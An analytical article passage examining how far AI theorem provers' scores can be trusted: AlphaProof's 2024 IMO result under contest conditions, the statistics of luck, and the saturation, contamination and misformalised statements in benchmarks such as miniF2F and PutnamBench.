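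One more point on either of the unsolved problems would have given the programs gold. They had no proofs to submit for those problems, because Lean accepts only complete proofs. It is hard to know whether a person reading AlphaProof's failed attempts would have found anything worth a point. Lean's strictness also helps the system, since a finished Lean proof can't lose a point for a missing case.

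AlphaProof also had to write every proof in Lean, which no contestant has to do. Myers gives the example of a 2004 IMO problem that asked which rectangles can be tiled with a certain hook-shaped piece. The hooks must line up with the grid of unit squares, which is so obvious to a person that solutions need not mention it. In Lean it has to be proved, and Myers expected that proving the general results needed for this would be a large project in itself.

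The burden of writing proofs in Lean seems heaviest in combinatorics, where AlphaProof failed. Myers's Lean solution to Problem 3 of 2024, submitted that December, was even longer than his record-length solution to Problem 5. The score doesn't show whether AlphaProof lacked the ideas for these problems or would have been unable to write those ideas in Lean.

Working in Lean also has advantages, however. Lean flags a failed step immediately, while a contestant who makes a mistake on page one may build on it until time runs out. Tactics such as `nlinarith` also do algebra that a student has to do by hand.

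### The score under stricter rules

| Rule | Problems that count | Points | Award in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As judged | 1, 2, 4, 6 | 28 | Silver |
| Contest time limit | 4 | 7 | Honourable mention |
| No human translation | 1, 2, 6 | 21 | Bronze |
| AlphaProof alone | 1, 2, 6 | 21 | Bronze |
| Problem 6 excluded because the choice of answer is unexplained | 1, 2, 4 | 21 | Bronze |
| One point of partial credit on Problem 3 or 5 | 1, 2, 4, 6 and part of another | 29 | Gold |

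The last row is hypothetical. The time limit lowers the score by far the most. It is also the only rule here whose effect is beyond dispute, because the contest sets the limit and Google DeepMind published the running times.

The 7 points come from this one run and don't show that AlphaProof can never solve a problem in an afternoon. On past IMO problems outside geometry, ordinary search solved 43.7% with 12 TPU-hours per problem and 33.2% with two TPU-minutes. If the exam had included an easier algebra problem, the system might have scored more within the time limit.

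### Tao and Gowers

The mathematician Terence Tao, an IMO gold medallist, made the general argument about contest conditions in July 2025, just after that year's olympiad. He wrote that there is no single level of ability to measure, because what an AI tool can do varies by several orders of magnitude with the resources and help it gets and with how people report the results. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (Mowshowitz, 2025) reprints the whole argument.

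Tao imagines a national team whose leader changes the rules. The leader might give the students several days per question, or put them in a time-acceleration machine that gives them months. He might rewrite the questions in a more convenient form, allow computer algebra and proof assistants, or let all six students work together. He might steer them away from dead ends, submit only the best of their six solutions, or quietly withdraw the team if none is good. Tao argues that, although the students still write every solution, a team that could not always reach bronze under normal conditions might reliably reach gold under some of these.

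Tao added that he did not have any particular result in mind, but several of his changes closely match the 2024 run: the extra days, the rewritten questions and the software. Others fit less well. Google DeepMind had arranged beforehand for outside judges to mark any solutions, so withdrawing quietly would have been harder. Tao counts a proof assistant as an aid, but AlphaProof also had to write its proofs in one.

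Mowshowitz accepts the objections but thinks they matter mainly for comparing one AI model with another. He argues that nearly all high-school students would still score zero with almost all of Tao's concessions. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks generous rules explain the whole result, but it doesn't justify calling the result a silver medal, because medals rank contestants who are all very good at olympiad problems. In 2024 the gold cut-off was only 13 points above the bronze one, less than the value of two problems. Concessions can easily raise an olympiad contestant's score by that much, even if they wouldn't help an average student.

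Timothy Gowers, the other judge, was more impressed. According to Scientific American, he wrote on X that only about 60 students had done better. The LessWrong discussion *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* quotes another of his posts, in which he listed the manual translation as one of his caveats but wrote that "the essential mathematics was done by the program". In the announcement, he called one of the non-obvious constructions very impressive and well beyond what he had thought possible at the time.

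Gowers was mainly judging the mathematics, and his view of it is hard to fault, because people translated the questions but the programs found the proofs. Tao was arguing about what can be inferred from the total score. Someone can agree with both and conclude that the programs produced four excellent solutions, and that nobody knows what medal they would have won under contest rules.

### How much was luck?

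Even with the conditions fixed, one exam is a small sample. AlphaProof's results on past IMO problems give a rough idea of how much the score could have varied. With its largest compute budget, it solved 72.6% of the problems in algebra, 75.7% in number theory and 20.3% in combinatorics. AlphaGeometry 2's rate in geometry was 84%, which Scientific American also reports. The 2024 announcement gave 83%, but the difference hardly affects the result.

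The 2024 paper had two algebra problems, two in combinatorics, and one each in number theory and geometry. Suppose that these rates are the chances of solving each problem, and that success on one doesn't affect the others. The chance of solving exactly the four problems that the programs did solve is then

0.726 × 0.726 × 0.757 × 0.84 × 0.797 × 0.797 ≈ 0.213,

where 0.797 is the chance of failing a combinatorics problem. There are 14 other ways to solve four of the six, and adding them brings the chance of four solutions to 35.8%. The same method gives the other totals.

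| Problems solved | Points | Chance | Award in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or 6 | 35 or 42 | 14.0% | Gold |
| 4 | 28 | 35.8% | Silver |
| 3 | 21 | 33.5% | Bronze |
| 2 or fewer | 14 or less | 16.7% | No medal |

The programs therefore had an even chance of silver or better. On average they would have solved about 3.5 problems, so they were slightly lucky to solve four.

Epoch AI nevertheless described AlphaProof as "a bit unlucky" in 2024, and the selection of problems supports this. If one of the two combinatorics problems had been a number theory problem instead, AlphaProof's chance of solving five or more problems would have risen from 14% to 34%. The medal also depends on each year's cut-offs. Between 2015 and 2024, 28 points would have won gold in 2015, 2017 and 2021, but only bronze in 2022.

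The model is crude. It gives every algebra problem the same chance, although Problem 1 is meant to be easy and only five contestants solved Problem 6. This doesn't matter much. With 95% for Problem 1 and 50% for Problem 6, the chance of gold drops to 13% and the chance of silver to 35%. The model also assumes that the results on different problems are independent, which is more doubtful. If the whole exam suits Lean badly, or a setting is wrong, several problems may fail together, and very high and very low scores become more likely than in the table.

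The rates may not fit the contest either. They come from the published version of AlphaProof, which may differ from the one used in July 2024, and the contest run may have used more or less computation per problem. Older IMO problems are often easier than recent ones, which would make the rates too optimistic. The rates would also be too optimistic if the benchmark statements included the answers, as in the Putnam example. The percentages are best read as a sign that bronze, silver and even gold were all realistic outcomes for the same system.

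### Problem 2, solved and unsolved

A chart in the Nature paper marks Problem 2 of 2024 as unsolved, which may be direct evidence of such variation. Thomas Moulin asked about the chart in the discussion that Wieser opened, but nobody had answered him when the archive was last updated, on 28 February 2026.

The chart most likely records a separate run, in which case chance alone could explain the failure. AlphaProof samples its tactics from the network's suggestions, and Gemini writes new variants for each round of extra training, so the system could well solve a problem near the limit of its ability in one run and fail in the next. If the programs had failed to solve Problem 2 in July 2024, they would have finished with 21 points and a bronze medal.

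The results may also differ because the benchmark run used a different version of AlphaProof, a smaller budget or a different formal statement, or because the chart contains a mistake. Even if both runs used the same setup, one success in two attempts is compatible with an underlying chance of success anywhere from about 1% to 99%.

None of this affects the proof that Lean accepted or the 7 points it earned. Contestants also sit the exam only once, and some silver medallists would have won bronze on another day. But a claim about the system's level is a claim about how it would usually perform. To support that claim, Google DeepMind would have to run the system on the same six problems several times with the contest settings and publish every score.

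## What is in the benchmarks, and what can a score on them show?

Six problems are too few to show how a system usually performs, so developers also test their provers on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of formal statements. A prover's solve rate is the share of statements for which it produces an accepted proof within a stated budget. This rate depends on the collection as much as on the prover. Hubert and colleagues report that AlphaProof, with its largest budget, solved 99.6% of the test half of the miniF2F benchmark, 58.3% of a set of past IMO problems and 56.1% of a set of Putnam competition problems.

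### miniF2F and saturation

miniF2F dates from 2021 and has 488 statements. They come from the IMO, from the AMC and AIME (two earlier rounds in the selection of the American team), and from school and university courses. Developers may use 244 of them, the validation half, to tune a system, and they report results on the other 244. Most of the problems are in algebra and number theory, according to *Reviving DSP for Advanced Theorem Proving in the Era of Reasoning Models* (2025). The creators wanted the same problems in several proof assistants, and they acknowledged in *MiniF2F* (2021) that they had included less geometry and combinatorics as a result, because some of the assistants could not easily express such problems. When Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CombiBench*, counted the combinatorics problems in miniF2F, they found none.

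Hubert and colleagues list the early scores on the test half, and Chung, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Goedel-Architect*, give the later ones:

| Date | Prover | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-f with expert iteration (OpenAI) | 36.6% |
| 2022 | HyperTree Proof Search | 41.0% |
| 2024 | InternLM2-Math-Plus-7B | 43.4% |
| April 2025 | Kimina-Prover Preview | 80.7% |
| April 2025 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 88.9% |
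| July 2025 | Seed-Prover | 99.6% |
| November 2025 | AlphaProof | 99.6% |
| June 2026 | Goedel-Architect | 100% |

The best score rose by 7 points between 2022 and 2024, and by 57 in the next two years. The trend is clear, but small differences between rows mean little because the provers had very different numbers of attempts and were not all tested on the same statements. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) list five versions of miniF2F in wide use and note that papers often don't identify the version used. Google DeepMind made another version, with its own corrections, for AlphaProof.

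Goedel-Architect proved 242 of the 244 test problems with one run each. The other two were Problem 6 of the 1984 IMO and an inequality in 100 variables from the list of candidate problems for the 2007 IMO. Chung and colleagues made several more attempts at these two, starting from natural-language proofs that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written. Seed-Prover had missed only the inequality.

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems solve nearly all of it. Its scores can then no longer rank those systems and may not show real progress. Raising AlphaProof's compute from two TPU-minutes to 500 TPU-days per problem added only 3 percentage points on miniF2F, or eight problems, because it already solved 96.3% with two TPU-minutes. The same increase added 25 percentage points on past IMO problems.

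A saturated benchmark still has some uses. A low score is still informative, because a new prover that scored only 60% on miniF2F in late 2026 would either be far behind or have been set up incorrectly. Developers can also compare the resources two systems use to reach the same score. But Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *h1*, left miniF2F out of their tests because current models solve essentially all of it, and they write that PutnamBench, its harder successor, now mainly tests efficiency.

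### PutnamBench, from one problem to all of them

The Putnam is a competition for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, with two three-hour sessions of six problems each. The median score is typically zero out of 120. A team at the University of Texas at Austin released PutnamBench in July 2024, with 672 Putnam problems in Lean, 640 in Isabelle and 412 in Rocq (Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues, *PutnamBench*, 2024). The problems include analysis, linear algebra and abstract algebra, which the IMO does not cover, as well as number theory and a little combinatorics. They generally get harder from the first to the sixth in each session (*Ax-Prover*, 2025), so even a single year covers a wide range of difficulty.

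One of the easiest Putnam problems, B1 from 1988, is to prove that if a and b are whole numbers greater than 1, then ab = xy + xz + yz + 1 for some positive whole numbers x, y and z. The only idea needed is to take x = a − 1, y = b − 1 and z = 1. Lean's automatic tactics can then do the algebra. OpenAI's GPT-4o found this proof in 2024.

About 60% of Putnam problems ask for an answer as well as a proof. PutnamBench keeps the answer separate from the rest of the statement, so developers can either supply it or make the system find it. The benchmark therefore has two tracks, and a score is hard to interpret without knowing which track it came from.

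When Tsoukalas (2024) announced the benchmark on the Lean community's chat server, the methods the team had tried could together prove only one of its 640 Lean statements at the time. In December 2025, *Aleph prover* (2025), from the company Logical Intelligence, gave a score of 637, against a previous best of 462 out of 660. Two weeks later the company had reached 668, and in August 2026 it announced a complete set of proofs, after correcting 28 faulty statements. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, came within three problems of a complete set in a single run of their system, EasyProver.

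| Date | System | Statements proved |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | All methods in the first evaluation | 1 of 640 |
| 22 December 2025 | Aleph Prover | 637 of 672 |
| 6 January 2026 | Aleph Prover | 668 of 672 |
| 25 August 2026 | Aleph Prover | 672 of 672 |
| October 2026 | EasyProver | 669 of 672 |
| 30 October 2026 | h1 with GPT-5.5 | 670 of 672, or all 672 with extra attempts |

Ganguly and colleagues found that the top score on the public PutnamBench leaderboard in October 2026 was 100%, both with and without the answers supplied. The benchmark thus went from almost unsolved to saturated in a little over two years. Readers need to check the denominator of scores from that period, because the Lean set grew from 640 statements to 672 and papers report percentages of 657, 658 or 660.

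### Collections closer to the IMO

Google DeepMind built formal-imo to test AlphaProof on past IMO problems. It has 258 statements: 107 in algebra, 77 in combinatorics and 74 in number theory. Experts translated them by hand, leaving out geometry because of gaps in Mathlib. Unlike miniF2F, formal-imo has no easier school problems to raise the score, so AlphaProof's 58.3% on it is a much better guide to its strength at the IMO than its 99.6% on miniF2F. The company has published the statements, but neither Moalla and colleagues nor Ganguly and colleagues tested their systems on them, so it is hard to say how far the newest provers have surpassed AlphaProof on these problems.

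CombiBench consists of 100 combinatorics problems. Of these, 36 are from the IMO, 12 are from other contests, 42 are exercises from a university textbook and 10 are easy questions from a school website. The IMO part covers every combinatorics problem from 2000 on, except one from 2004 that depends on a picture. In 45 problems, the solver must find an answer as well as prove it.

These problems take unusual effort to state in Lean. More than half of the statements in CombiBench are over ten lines long, and the longest is 67. Liu and colleagues used translators with at least a year's experience of Lean, who still needed more than three hours for almost every IMO-level problem and more than eight for some. In May 2025, the best model the team tested proved 7 of the 100 problems. That was before most of the progress on PutnamBench, so the result is weak evidence of what the provers of late 2026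 can do. *ProofEvolve* (2026) is one recent system whose developers still use the benchmark.

Kung, Song and colleagues (2026) introduced a newer benchmark, Lean-IMO-Bench, in *LEAP* because they considered miniF2F and PutnamBench saturated. Lean experts translated its 60 IMO-style problems by hand from an existing natural-language benchmark. The 30 Basic problems range from below IMO level to a medium IMO problem. The 30 Advanced problems go up to the hardest IMO level, and some are new.

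Kung and colleagues tested several systems on it, including Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent. Each of these two proved 23 of the Basic problems, but Numina-Lean-Agent proved 13 of the Advanced problems and Aristotle only 6. Scores on the easier half alone would not have shown this large difference. Kung and colleagues' own system, LEAP, scored highest, with 25 Basic problems (83.3%) and 17 Advanced problems (56.7%). Later papers from other groups, including *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026), also use the benchmark.

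These collections overlap. The recent combinatorics problems in formal-imo should largely be the same as the 36 in CombiBench, and miniF2F also draws on the IMO, so a system that does well on all three has passed fewer independent tests than it seems to have.

### How the mix of subjects changes the total

AlphaProof's 58.3% on formal-imo averages strong results in algebra and number theory with weak ones in combinatorics. The same prover would have scored higher on a collection with less combinatorics.

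The table below shows the size of this effect by applying AlphaProof's solve rates on formal-imo (72.6% in algebra, 75.7% in number theory and 20.3% in combinatorics) to problem sets with different shares of combinatorics. The ratio of algebra to number theory stays the same throughout.

| Share of combinatorics | Where that share occurs | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | miniF2F | 73.9% |
| 4% | PutnamBench | 71.5% |
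| 30% | formal-imo | 57.9% |
| 40% | The five non-geometry problems of the 2024 IMO | 52.4% |
| 100% | CombiBench | 20.3% |

The rows differ only in their mix of subjects. The prover and the difficulty within each subject stay the same, yet the total varies by more than 50 points. These totals are not predictions for the benchmarks named, whose problems also differ in difficulty and in their other subjects. The 57.9% is slightly below the published figure, but the gap is too small to matter here.

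The rates also show that AlphaProof had more room to improve on formal-imo in combinatorics than in algebra. Solving every remaining combinatorics problem would have raised its total by 24 points, compared with 11 for algebra.

In June 2026, AI systems were still weaker at combinatorics than at algebra and number theory. LEAP proved every algebra and number theory problem in the Advanced half of Lean-IMO-Bench but only two of the eight in combinatorics. The gap has probably narrowed since. PutnamBench's 29 combinatorics problems have now been solved, and by October several systems had proved all six problems of the 2026 IMO. A new score on CombiBench or formal-imo would test this more directly.

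Leaving out geometry can make as large a difference. LEAP proved 42 of the 60 problems in Lean-IMO-Bench (70%), but only 2 of the 14 geometry problems. Without geometry, its score would be 40 out of 46 (87%). Kung and colleagues link the low geometry scores to the known difficulty of formalizing olympiad geometry in Lean without specialized additions. A score that excludes geometry, as formal-imo's does, is a reasonable measure of a general prover, but it covers only part of the IMO.

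### How precise is a score?

Suppose that a benchmark is a random sample from a large supply of similar problems. A prover that can solve half of that supply will not solve exactly half of every sample. If it solves a share p of n problems, the usual 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The formula gives a margin of 6 percentage points either way for AlphaProof's 58.3% on 258 problems, and 7 points for its 56.1% on 189 Putnam problems. It is inaccurate for very small samples and for scores near 0% or 100%, so the table uses an exact calculation. Each range contains the underlying solve rates that are reasonably compatible with the result.

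| Result | Score | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof on formal-imo | 58.3% of 258 | 52–64% |
| AlphaProof on its Putnam test set | 106 of 189 | 49–63% |
| AlphaProof on miniF2F | 243 of 244 | 97.7–99.99% |
| LEAP on Lean-IMO-Bench Advanced | 17 of 30 | 37–75% |
| Any system on a six-problem contest | 6 of 6 | 54–100% |

The system that scored 99.6% on miniF2F missed one problem. A system that scores 100% has solved only one more, and that difference could easily be due to chance. So could the differences between the top PutnamBench scores of 669, 670 and 672.

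formal-imo is meant to contain all past IMO problems outside geometry, so the claim that AlphaProof solved 58.3% of them involves no sampling of problems. The margin matters only when someone uses the figure to predict results on future problems, and it understates the uncertainty in those predictions because recent IMO problems are often harder than older ones.

A second source of error is that the same system may solve a problem in one run and miss it in the next, as may have happened to AlphaProof with Problem 2 of 2024. Developers can measure this variation by repeating the test. ProofEvolve's scores, for example, are averages over three runs. AlphaProof's 58.3% may also be an average, since it corresponds to 150.4 problems rather than a whole number.

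Two systems that attempt the same problems can be compared more precisely than these ranges suggest, because only the problems that one solved and the other missed affect the difference between their scores. On the Advanced half of Lean-IMO-Bench, LEAP led Numina-Lean-Agent by 17 to 13. The evidence for LEAP is strongest if it solved everything Numina-Lean-Agent did and four more. Even then, if the two were equally good, all four of those problems would go to the same system one time in eight. The lead suggests that LEAP is better, but 30 problems are too few to settle it. Publishing the result for each problem, as Hubert and colleagues did for formal-imo, lets others make this comparison.

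### Solutions in the training data

Nearly all of these problems come from past contests, and people have posted solutions online for years. A language model may have been trained on many of these solutions. Such contamination cannot make a false proof pass the kernel, but Ganguly and colleagues point out that it affects how to interpret their results. They can't rule it out because they built EasyProver on an Anthropic model whose training cutoff is not public.

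Tsoukalas and colleagues argued that direct contamination of PutnamBench was impossible because nobody had written formal proofs of its problems. That was a good argument in 2024, but at least one system has now proved every statement, and any proofs its developers put online may end up in the next model's training data. Tsoukalas said at the launch that the team would keep proofs out of the benchmark's files to limit such leaks. Two CombiBench problems, 3 and 5 from the 2024 IMO, already have complete proofs in Mathlib, which is standard training material for provers.

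Outsiders can't check proofs that are kept secret. One way around this is to submit results to the benchmark's authors for verification, as Logical Intelligence did with PutnamBench. Kung and colleagues instead published LEAP's Lean solutions, which lets anyone compile and check them but also train models on them.

Remembering a solution in ordinary language would make little difference to a model that writes Lean as poorly as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Kung and colleagues gave it a correct written proof of each problem in Lean-IMO-Bench and asked it to produce the Lean version in one go. With 128 attempts per problem, it solved 20% of the Basic problems and 3.3% of the Advanced ones, exactly as many as without the written proofs.

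One result suggests that contamination is most likely to help the systems at the top of the leaderboard, which are good enough at Lean to use a remembered idea. When Chung and colleagues gave Goedel-Architect AI-written natural-language proofs to start from, its PutnamBench score rose from 508 to 597. The system also had four attempts instead of one, so the gain can't be credited to the proofs alone.

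Hubert and colleagues took more precautions than most. They kept Lean code out of AlphaProof's first stage of training, and they discarded any document too similar to a benchmark problem before translating the rest into Lean. They also split PutnamBench, reserving the 189 problems from even-numbered years since 1990 as a test set and allowing AlphaProof to train on the others. For a fair comparison, they recalculated earlier provers' scores on the same 189 problems. AlphaProof solved 106, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 10 and Kimina-Prover solved 3.

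Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that the web text in the first stage may have included ordinary-language solutions to some old problems. Hints could also have come from the variants that Gemini wrote for test-time reinforcement learning. Gemini's training data may well have included solutions to past IMO problems, and a lemma it proposed could have contained part of one. Such hints can't explain most of the result, because AlphaProof solved 43.7% of formal-imo by search alone, but they could have contributed to the rise to 58.3% with test-time reinforcement learning.

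A held-out set like the 189 Putnam problems also works only for systems whose developers keep it out of their training data. Most of the leading provers of 2026 run on general-purpose models, and the companies that trained those models did not promise to exclude Putnam problems from even-numbered years.

### Problems that no model has seen

The surest way to avoid testing a model on problems it saw in training is to use problems that appeared after its training ended. Chung and colleagues tested their system, Goedel-Architect, on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which took place after the training cutoff of every model in the system. It proved three of the six problems, far below its scores of 100% on miniF2F and 88.8% on PutnamBench.

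The drop is weak evidence of contamination in the older benchmarks, because the USAMO is also much harder than most of miniF2F and three out of six is compatible with any underlying rate from 12% to 88%. A better comparison uses old and new problems from the same contest. Moalla and colleagues ran h1 with GPT-5.2 on the 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, choosing that model because it predates the problems or their solutions. h1 proved all 12. A system that could solve only 78% of such problems would prove all 12 about one time in twenty. Memorized solutions are therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the very high scores on PutnamBench, at least for systems this strong. The new problems also still separated models, since Claude Opus 4.5 proved seven in the same set-up.

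EasyProver also proved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, but Ganguly and colleagues reported this in October 2026, and by then their model may have trained on solutions. Its score is therefore weaker evidence than the same score from GPT-5.2. To judge a result on a recent contest, a reader needs the date of the contest and the training cutoff of every model in the system, including any that only supplied hints or natural-language proofs.

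Recent contests also provide few problems. The 2025 Putnam, the 2026 USAMO and the 2026 IMO have 24 in total, so a score of 50% would have a margin of error of 20 points either way. Each new problem also has to be translated into Lean quickly, which leaves less time for checking than the statements in an established benchmark have had. Writing original problems, as Lean-IMO-Bench does for some of its Advanced half, avoids the wait for the next contest. Those problems protect against contamination only until solutions circulate, and LEAP's proofs are already online.

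## Does the formal statement say what the contest problem says?

A solve rate counts proofs of formal statements, and Lean's kernel cannot check whether those statements match the contest problems. Lean rejects a statement that contains a syntax error or combines incompatible types of object, such as a number and a set. It compiles almost any other statement, including one that is false, trivial or about a different problem.

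### One equation, written wrongly

Problem 3 of the 2021 AMC 12B, which AoPS Wiki's *2021 AMC 12B Problems/Problem 3* reproduces, gives the equation

2 + 1/(1 + 1/(2 + 2/(3 + x))) = 144/53

and asks for x. The options are 3/4, 7/8, 14/15, 37/38 and 52/53. A contestant can subtract the whole number from both sides and take reciprocals, three times over, to get x = 3/4, or simply try the options.

In miniF2F this problem is called `amc12b_2021_p3`. Its formal statement says that if a real number x satisfies the equation, then x = 3/4. The first three versions below are hypothetical, but Lean would compile them too. The last row is the actual statement.

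| Mistake | Resulting statement | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Missing hypothesis | Every real number x equals 3/4 | False, so no prover can succeed |
| Wrong number type | The same equation and goal, but x is a natural number | The hypothesis is contradictory, so anything follows |
| Simplified goal | x is positive | True, but far easier than the problem |
| Answer written in | x equals 3/4 | True, but the solver doesn't have to find the answer |

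The second row is the most deceptive. Lean rounds down when it divides natural numbers, so 2/(3 + x) is 0, 1/2 is 0, and the left-hand side comes to 3. The right-hand side, 144/53, rounds down to 2. The hypothesis therefore reduces to 3 = 2, which is false, so any conclusion follows from it. A prover could prove that x is 1,000, and the kernel would be correct to accept the proof.

Even the real version differs slightly from the problem on paper. In Lean, dividing by zero gives 0, which Lean users call a junk value. At x = −3 the original expression is undefined, but in Lean its left-hand side equals 8/3. Since 8/3 is not 144/53, the theorem is still true. But a Lean proof has to rule out −3, −4 and −11/3, which a contestant can ignore because each makes a denominator zero.

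### Errors in published statements

Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, checked all 488 miniF2F problems and found examples of most of these mistakes. One problem asks for a proof that r³ + 1/r³ = 5778 if the cube root of r plus its reciprocal is 3. In school mathematics the cube root of −8 is −2, but Mathlib's power function gives 1 because it is defined through complex numbers. As a result, some negative values of r satisfy the formal hypothesis but not the conclusion. Ospanov and colleagues proved in Lean that such a counterexample exists.

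Simplified goals are more common. A problem from the 2000 AMC is to find the largest value of an expression, which is 112. The formal statement required only a proof that the expression never exceeds 112, which doesn't show that it can equal 112. Problem 6 of the 1983 IMO is to prove an inequality and find when its two sides are equal, but miniF2F left out the second part. Problem 5 of the 1997 IMO is to find all pairs of positive integers that satisfy an equation. The formal statement required a proof that every solution is one of three listed pairs, but not that those pairs are solutions.

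Hubert and colleagues also found contradictory hypotheses in miniF2F, as well as statements that AlphaProof could have disproved. Subtraction can also make a formal statement wrong, because Lean gives 3 − 5 = 0 for natural numbers. According to *IMO Lean formalization conventions*, an AI system attempting Problem 6 of the 2001 IMO encountered a miniF2F statement that was wrong for this reason.

Sometimes the English text of a problem is wrong before anyone formalizes it. Most of the exam papers from before 2006 on the IMO's website are retyped. The website's version of Problem 5 from 1971 asks for a proof that a finite set with a certain property exists, and the empty set trivially has that property. David Renshaw pointed this out in *Suggested formalization conventions* (Myers, 2025), a discussion on the Lean community's chat server. Joseph Myers replied with a link to a scan of the original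 paper, which has the word "non-empty". He also knew of a retyped problem from 1981 that has cubes instead of squares. The English text that accompanies AlphaProof's set of past IMO problems often comes from copies that, according to Google's *The formal-imo benchmark*, frequently contradict each other.

### What happened when miniF2F was corrected

Ospanov and colleagues corrected more than 300 of the Lean statements. Sixteen had been unprovable, 13 of them in the test half. They published two corrected sets: miniF2F-v2s (simplified), in which the English and Lean versions match but may both include the answer, and miniF2F-v2c (competition), which restores the wording of the contests. The AMC equation now exists in three versions:

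| Version | English text | Formal goal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The question, the five options and the correct answer | x = 3/4 |
| v2s | The question and the correct answer | x = 3/4 |
| v2c | The question and the five options | x is one of the five options |

In practice, a system has to find the right option to prove the v2c goal. This adds little work here, because the same algebra finds and proves x = 3/4. It adds much more work for IMO problems, where v2c offers no options and leaves the answer blank.

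Corrections can raise or lower a score. Repairing a false statement gives provers one more problem they can solve, but restoring a missing part makes a problem harder. The table shows both effects for the small version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, with 32 attempts per problem. The last two rows are calculated from its overall solve rates, 73.4% and 68.1%, assuming the first three groups don't overlap.

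| Test problems | Number | Solved in the original | Solved in v2s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprovable in the original | 13 | 0 | 5 |
| Simplified in the original | 40 | 36 | 29 |
| Excessively simplified in the original | 45 | 37 | 27 |
| All others | 146 | 106 | 105 |
| Total | 244 | 179 | 166 |

All five provers in the study scored 5 to 10 percentage points lower on v2s than on the original test half, but their order stayed the same. Comparing scores from different copies can still be misleading. The prover Goedel-V2 scored 74.2% on v2s, almost the same as DeepSeek's 73.4% on the original, but it was ahead of DeepSeek by 9 points on the original and by 6 on v2s.

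The 13 unprovable statements also limit the possible score on the original test half to 231 out of 244, or 94.7%. AlphaProof and Seed-Prover both scored 99.6%, which is possible only if someone had repaired at least some of those statements. For AlphaProof's copy of *MiniF2F*, Google DeepMind removed all the false statements it knew of and strengthened many others to match the English. The strengthening probably made the test harder. Hubert and colleagues took the other provers' scores from those provers' papers and advise caution in comparing them. They handled PutnamBench better, because the errors they found there were corrected in the public benchmark, so later developers could use the same repaired statements.

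People can also disagree about what counts as a correction. A problem from the 1990 AIME asks for the positive solution of an equation with three fractions. The miniF2F version assumed that none of the denominators is zero. Ospanov and colleagues removed these assumptions as unfair help, so a prover now has to show that junk values, such as 1/0 = 0, don't produce extra solutions. *IMO Lean formalization conventions* recommends including such assumptions, because a problem containing a fraction already implies that its denominator isn't zero. That seems the better rule, since no contestant has to consider junk values.

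Another disputable case is a problem about the distance between the two points where a parabola meets a line. The original formal statement named the coordinates of the points, which Ospanov and colleagues classed as an excessive simplification, although writing down coordinates is an obvious first step. Their own corrections may also contain mistakes. The English answer options for Problem 9 of the 2021 AMC 12B include 0, 1, 2 and log₂5, but the Lean version printed in their paper lists 2, 4, 6, 30 and 32.

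### How accurately do machines translate?

A fully automatic system has to translate the contest problem into Lean itself. Researchers usually measure a translator's accuracy by having one language model turn the Lean statement back into English and another compare the result with the original. This method rated about 97% of the translator Herald's miniF2F statements correct, but Lean experts who reviewed its output for Ospanov and colleagues accepted only about 66%. For Kimina-Prover's translator, the automated judge accepted 98% and the experts about 89%.

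The automated judges often missed small differences that changed the meaning of a statement. But part of the gap may come from the test's design. Each translator made 128 attempts per problem. The experts read only the first one that compiled, whereas a translator seems to have passed the automated check if the judge accepted any of its attempts. If a judge wrongly accepts 3% of bad translations and its errors are independent, it will accept at least one of 128 bad attempts 98% of the time.

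With a single attempt per problem, the judge was stricter than the experts. It accepted 59% of the Kimina translator's statements on the original test half, while the experts accepted 88%. An accuracy figure from an automated judge can therefore be much too high or much too low.

Hubert and colleagues used a panel of about three Lean experts to assess AlphaProof's translator. It translated 60% of 50 IMO problems correctly, with rates of 81% in algebra, 77% in number theory and 33% in combinatorics. On 50 Putnam problems it got 64% right, with rates ranging from 73% in number theory to 55% in geometry. These figures are for one final translation per problem, but the system chose that translation after taking a majority vote among several candidates, checking that the meaning survived translation back into English, and briefly trying to prove or disprove the statement.

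With samples of 50, each overall rate has a margin of error of about 13 or 14 percentage points. The rates are lower than the Kimina translator's on miniF2F, but IMO problems are much harder to state than most of miniF2F. If the rates for each subject applied to the 2024 IMO, and success on one problem didn't affect the others, the translator would have had about a 6% chance of translating all five non-geometry problems correctly. Human translation therefore gave AlphaProof a more reliable start.

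Hubert and colleagues used equivalence proofs to check translations for training. This is stricter than asking a language model, but it can pass two unrelated statements. Any two true statements are logically equivalent, so a strong prover could establish the equivalence by proving each statement separately. Using a low-powered AlphaProof makes this less likely for hard problems, because it usually can't prove either statement outright, but it can still happen with easy ones.

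### From the English problem to a proof

Ospanov and colleagues also combined translators and provers into a complete pipeline. A problem could fail because the translation didn't compile, because it compiled but had the wrong meaning, or because the prover didn't find a proof. Their headline result was about 36%, compared with the roughly 67% one might expect from a translator reported to be 97% accurate and a prover reported to solve 69% of miniF2F.

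The paper gives two main reasons. The translators were less accurate than the automated judges had rated them, and many miniF2F statements were easier than faithful translations of the same problems would have been. A prover that did well on the simplified statements could fail on the full problems.

In the paper's detailed tables, the Kimina translator and Goedel-V2 together did better than the 36%, as the table shows for the test half. The stricter column gives no credit for proofs of excessively simplified problems.

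| Version of miniF2F | All accepted proofs | Stricter marking |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.5% | 49.2% |
| v2s | 74.2% | 69.7% |
| v2c | 65.6% | 61.5% |

More than a third of the accepted proofs on the original set were for problems that the translation or the benchmark had made much too easy. Some of these problems were already too easy in the benchmark's English text. For the 1997 IMO problem, miniF2F had reworded the English to match its simplified Lean statement, so even a perfect translation would not have produced the contest problem.

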